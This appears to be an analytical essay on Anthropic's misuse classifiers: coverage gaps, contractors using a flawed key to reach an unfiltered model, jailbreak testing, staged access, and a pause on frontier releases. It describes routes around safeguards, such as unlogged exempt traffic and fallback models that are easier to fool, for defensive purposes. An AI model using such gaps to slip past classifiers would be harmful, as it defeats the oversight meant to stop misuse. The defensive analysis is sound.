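Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had not considered these platforms. The company has since changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and it writes that the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had already found one such issue, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to the powerful Mythos Preview with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off the access within 90 minutes.

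Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives Anthropic credit for disclosing all this. But if he heard that somebody had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had gone around them without a jailbreak. Hundreds of hours of red-teaming can't detect that kind of failure, because the testers attack a system with the classifier running.

### The hold on general release

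On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. He explained that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause had already delayed some launches. It has no fixed end and depends on the classifiers improving, although headlines concentrated on a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model.

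In his explanation, Amodei doesn't say which test the classifiers failed, or whether they missed too many attacks or blocked too much harmless work. Both are plausible after the summer's experience. A filter strict enough for a stronger model might annoy customers too much to sell, and loosening it until they would tolerate it might let too many attacks through.

Anthropic may also have had other motives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Still, delaying products is a costly way to win approval, and it is hard to see why a company would publicly call its safeguards inadequate if it thought otherwise.

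### Whether filters can keep up with stronger models

The main argument against relying on filters is that a miss does more damage as models become more capable. If a new model makes each successful misuse ten times as harmful, its filter has to let through a tenth as many just to keep the expected harm the same. Anthropic says that all current safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that people will probably find universal ones in time. Participants in an external bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test before launch. Mowshowitz notes that the institute seems much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and sees no reason to think it is close to the best an attacker could do.

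Filters also block more legitimate questions as models get stronger. When a model can plan real laboratory work, more ordinary-looking questions become dangerous, so the filter has to block a wider range of them. Anthropic went from blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons to blocking nearly all of biology in a single release. It has since restored much of that access for patients and students, but not for working biologists.

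Anthropic says that without a broad filter, it would have had to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it developed a precise one. Instead, most users got the full model at once, and the filter was narrowed later. The filter also doesn't have to stop every attack by itself. Anthropic keeps traffic from these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, and it hopes to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

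Staged access gives legitimate experts a way around the filter. Security partners could use Mythos 5 from the first day, and a verification programme now admits some life scientists. This reduces the harm that the broad public filter does to research, but only for people who can get in. paddo reports that the life-science programme is limited to US organisations and had only just enrolled its first participants in September. Staged access can also match the filter to the model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, biology questions don't trigger a fallback on Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less dangerous in that field. But vetting people can also fail, as the case of the contractors with the stolen key showed.

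Records of actual misuse offer limited evidence that the filters work. Anthropic (2026) published case studies of malicious operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one involved Fable or Mythos models. However, Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of that period, and the case studies can't include attackers who went undetected.

Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's overall standard of safety badly inadequate, but accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The disagreement is mostly about the next models. Filters with staged access seem defensible as long as the company is willing to withhold a model when the filter isn't good enough. The November hold suggests that Anthropic is sometimes willing to do this, and that its models have been improving faster than its filters.

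### Coverage, logs and the fallback path

Anthropic's missing classifiers would have been easy to spot with a simple count. An operator can compare the number of exchanges that its models handled with the number that its classifiers scored, separately for each product, vendor and internal tool. A gap means that some traffic is bypassing the check. The number of flags is informative too. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's later production system, 133 million exchanges would produce

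133,000,000 × 0.0005 = 66,500 flags

The absence of flags for eleven months on a platform that size should have triggered an alert, especially since some users' job was to ask forbidden questions.

Turning off blocking for red-teamers is reasonable, because they need to see what the model would say, but that was no reason to turn off the logs too. If blocking and logging are controlled separately, the classifier can keep scoring exempt traffic without interrupting anyone, and reviewers can look at what it flags. Each exemption should also have a named owner and an expiry date, so that a setting made for a few colleagues doesn't end up covering 50,000 contractors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related measure, new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

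A service that uses a fallback model needs to test the complete system with the same attacks it uses on the main model, and record which model gave each answer. Otherwise a low overall rate of successful attacks can hide a fallback model that fails often. Falling back may be the worse choice for an agent that reads untrusted email or web pages, since an older model can be easier to fool. The service could remove the agent's access to sensitive tools when it switches models, or stop and ask the user.
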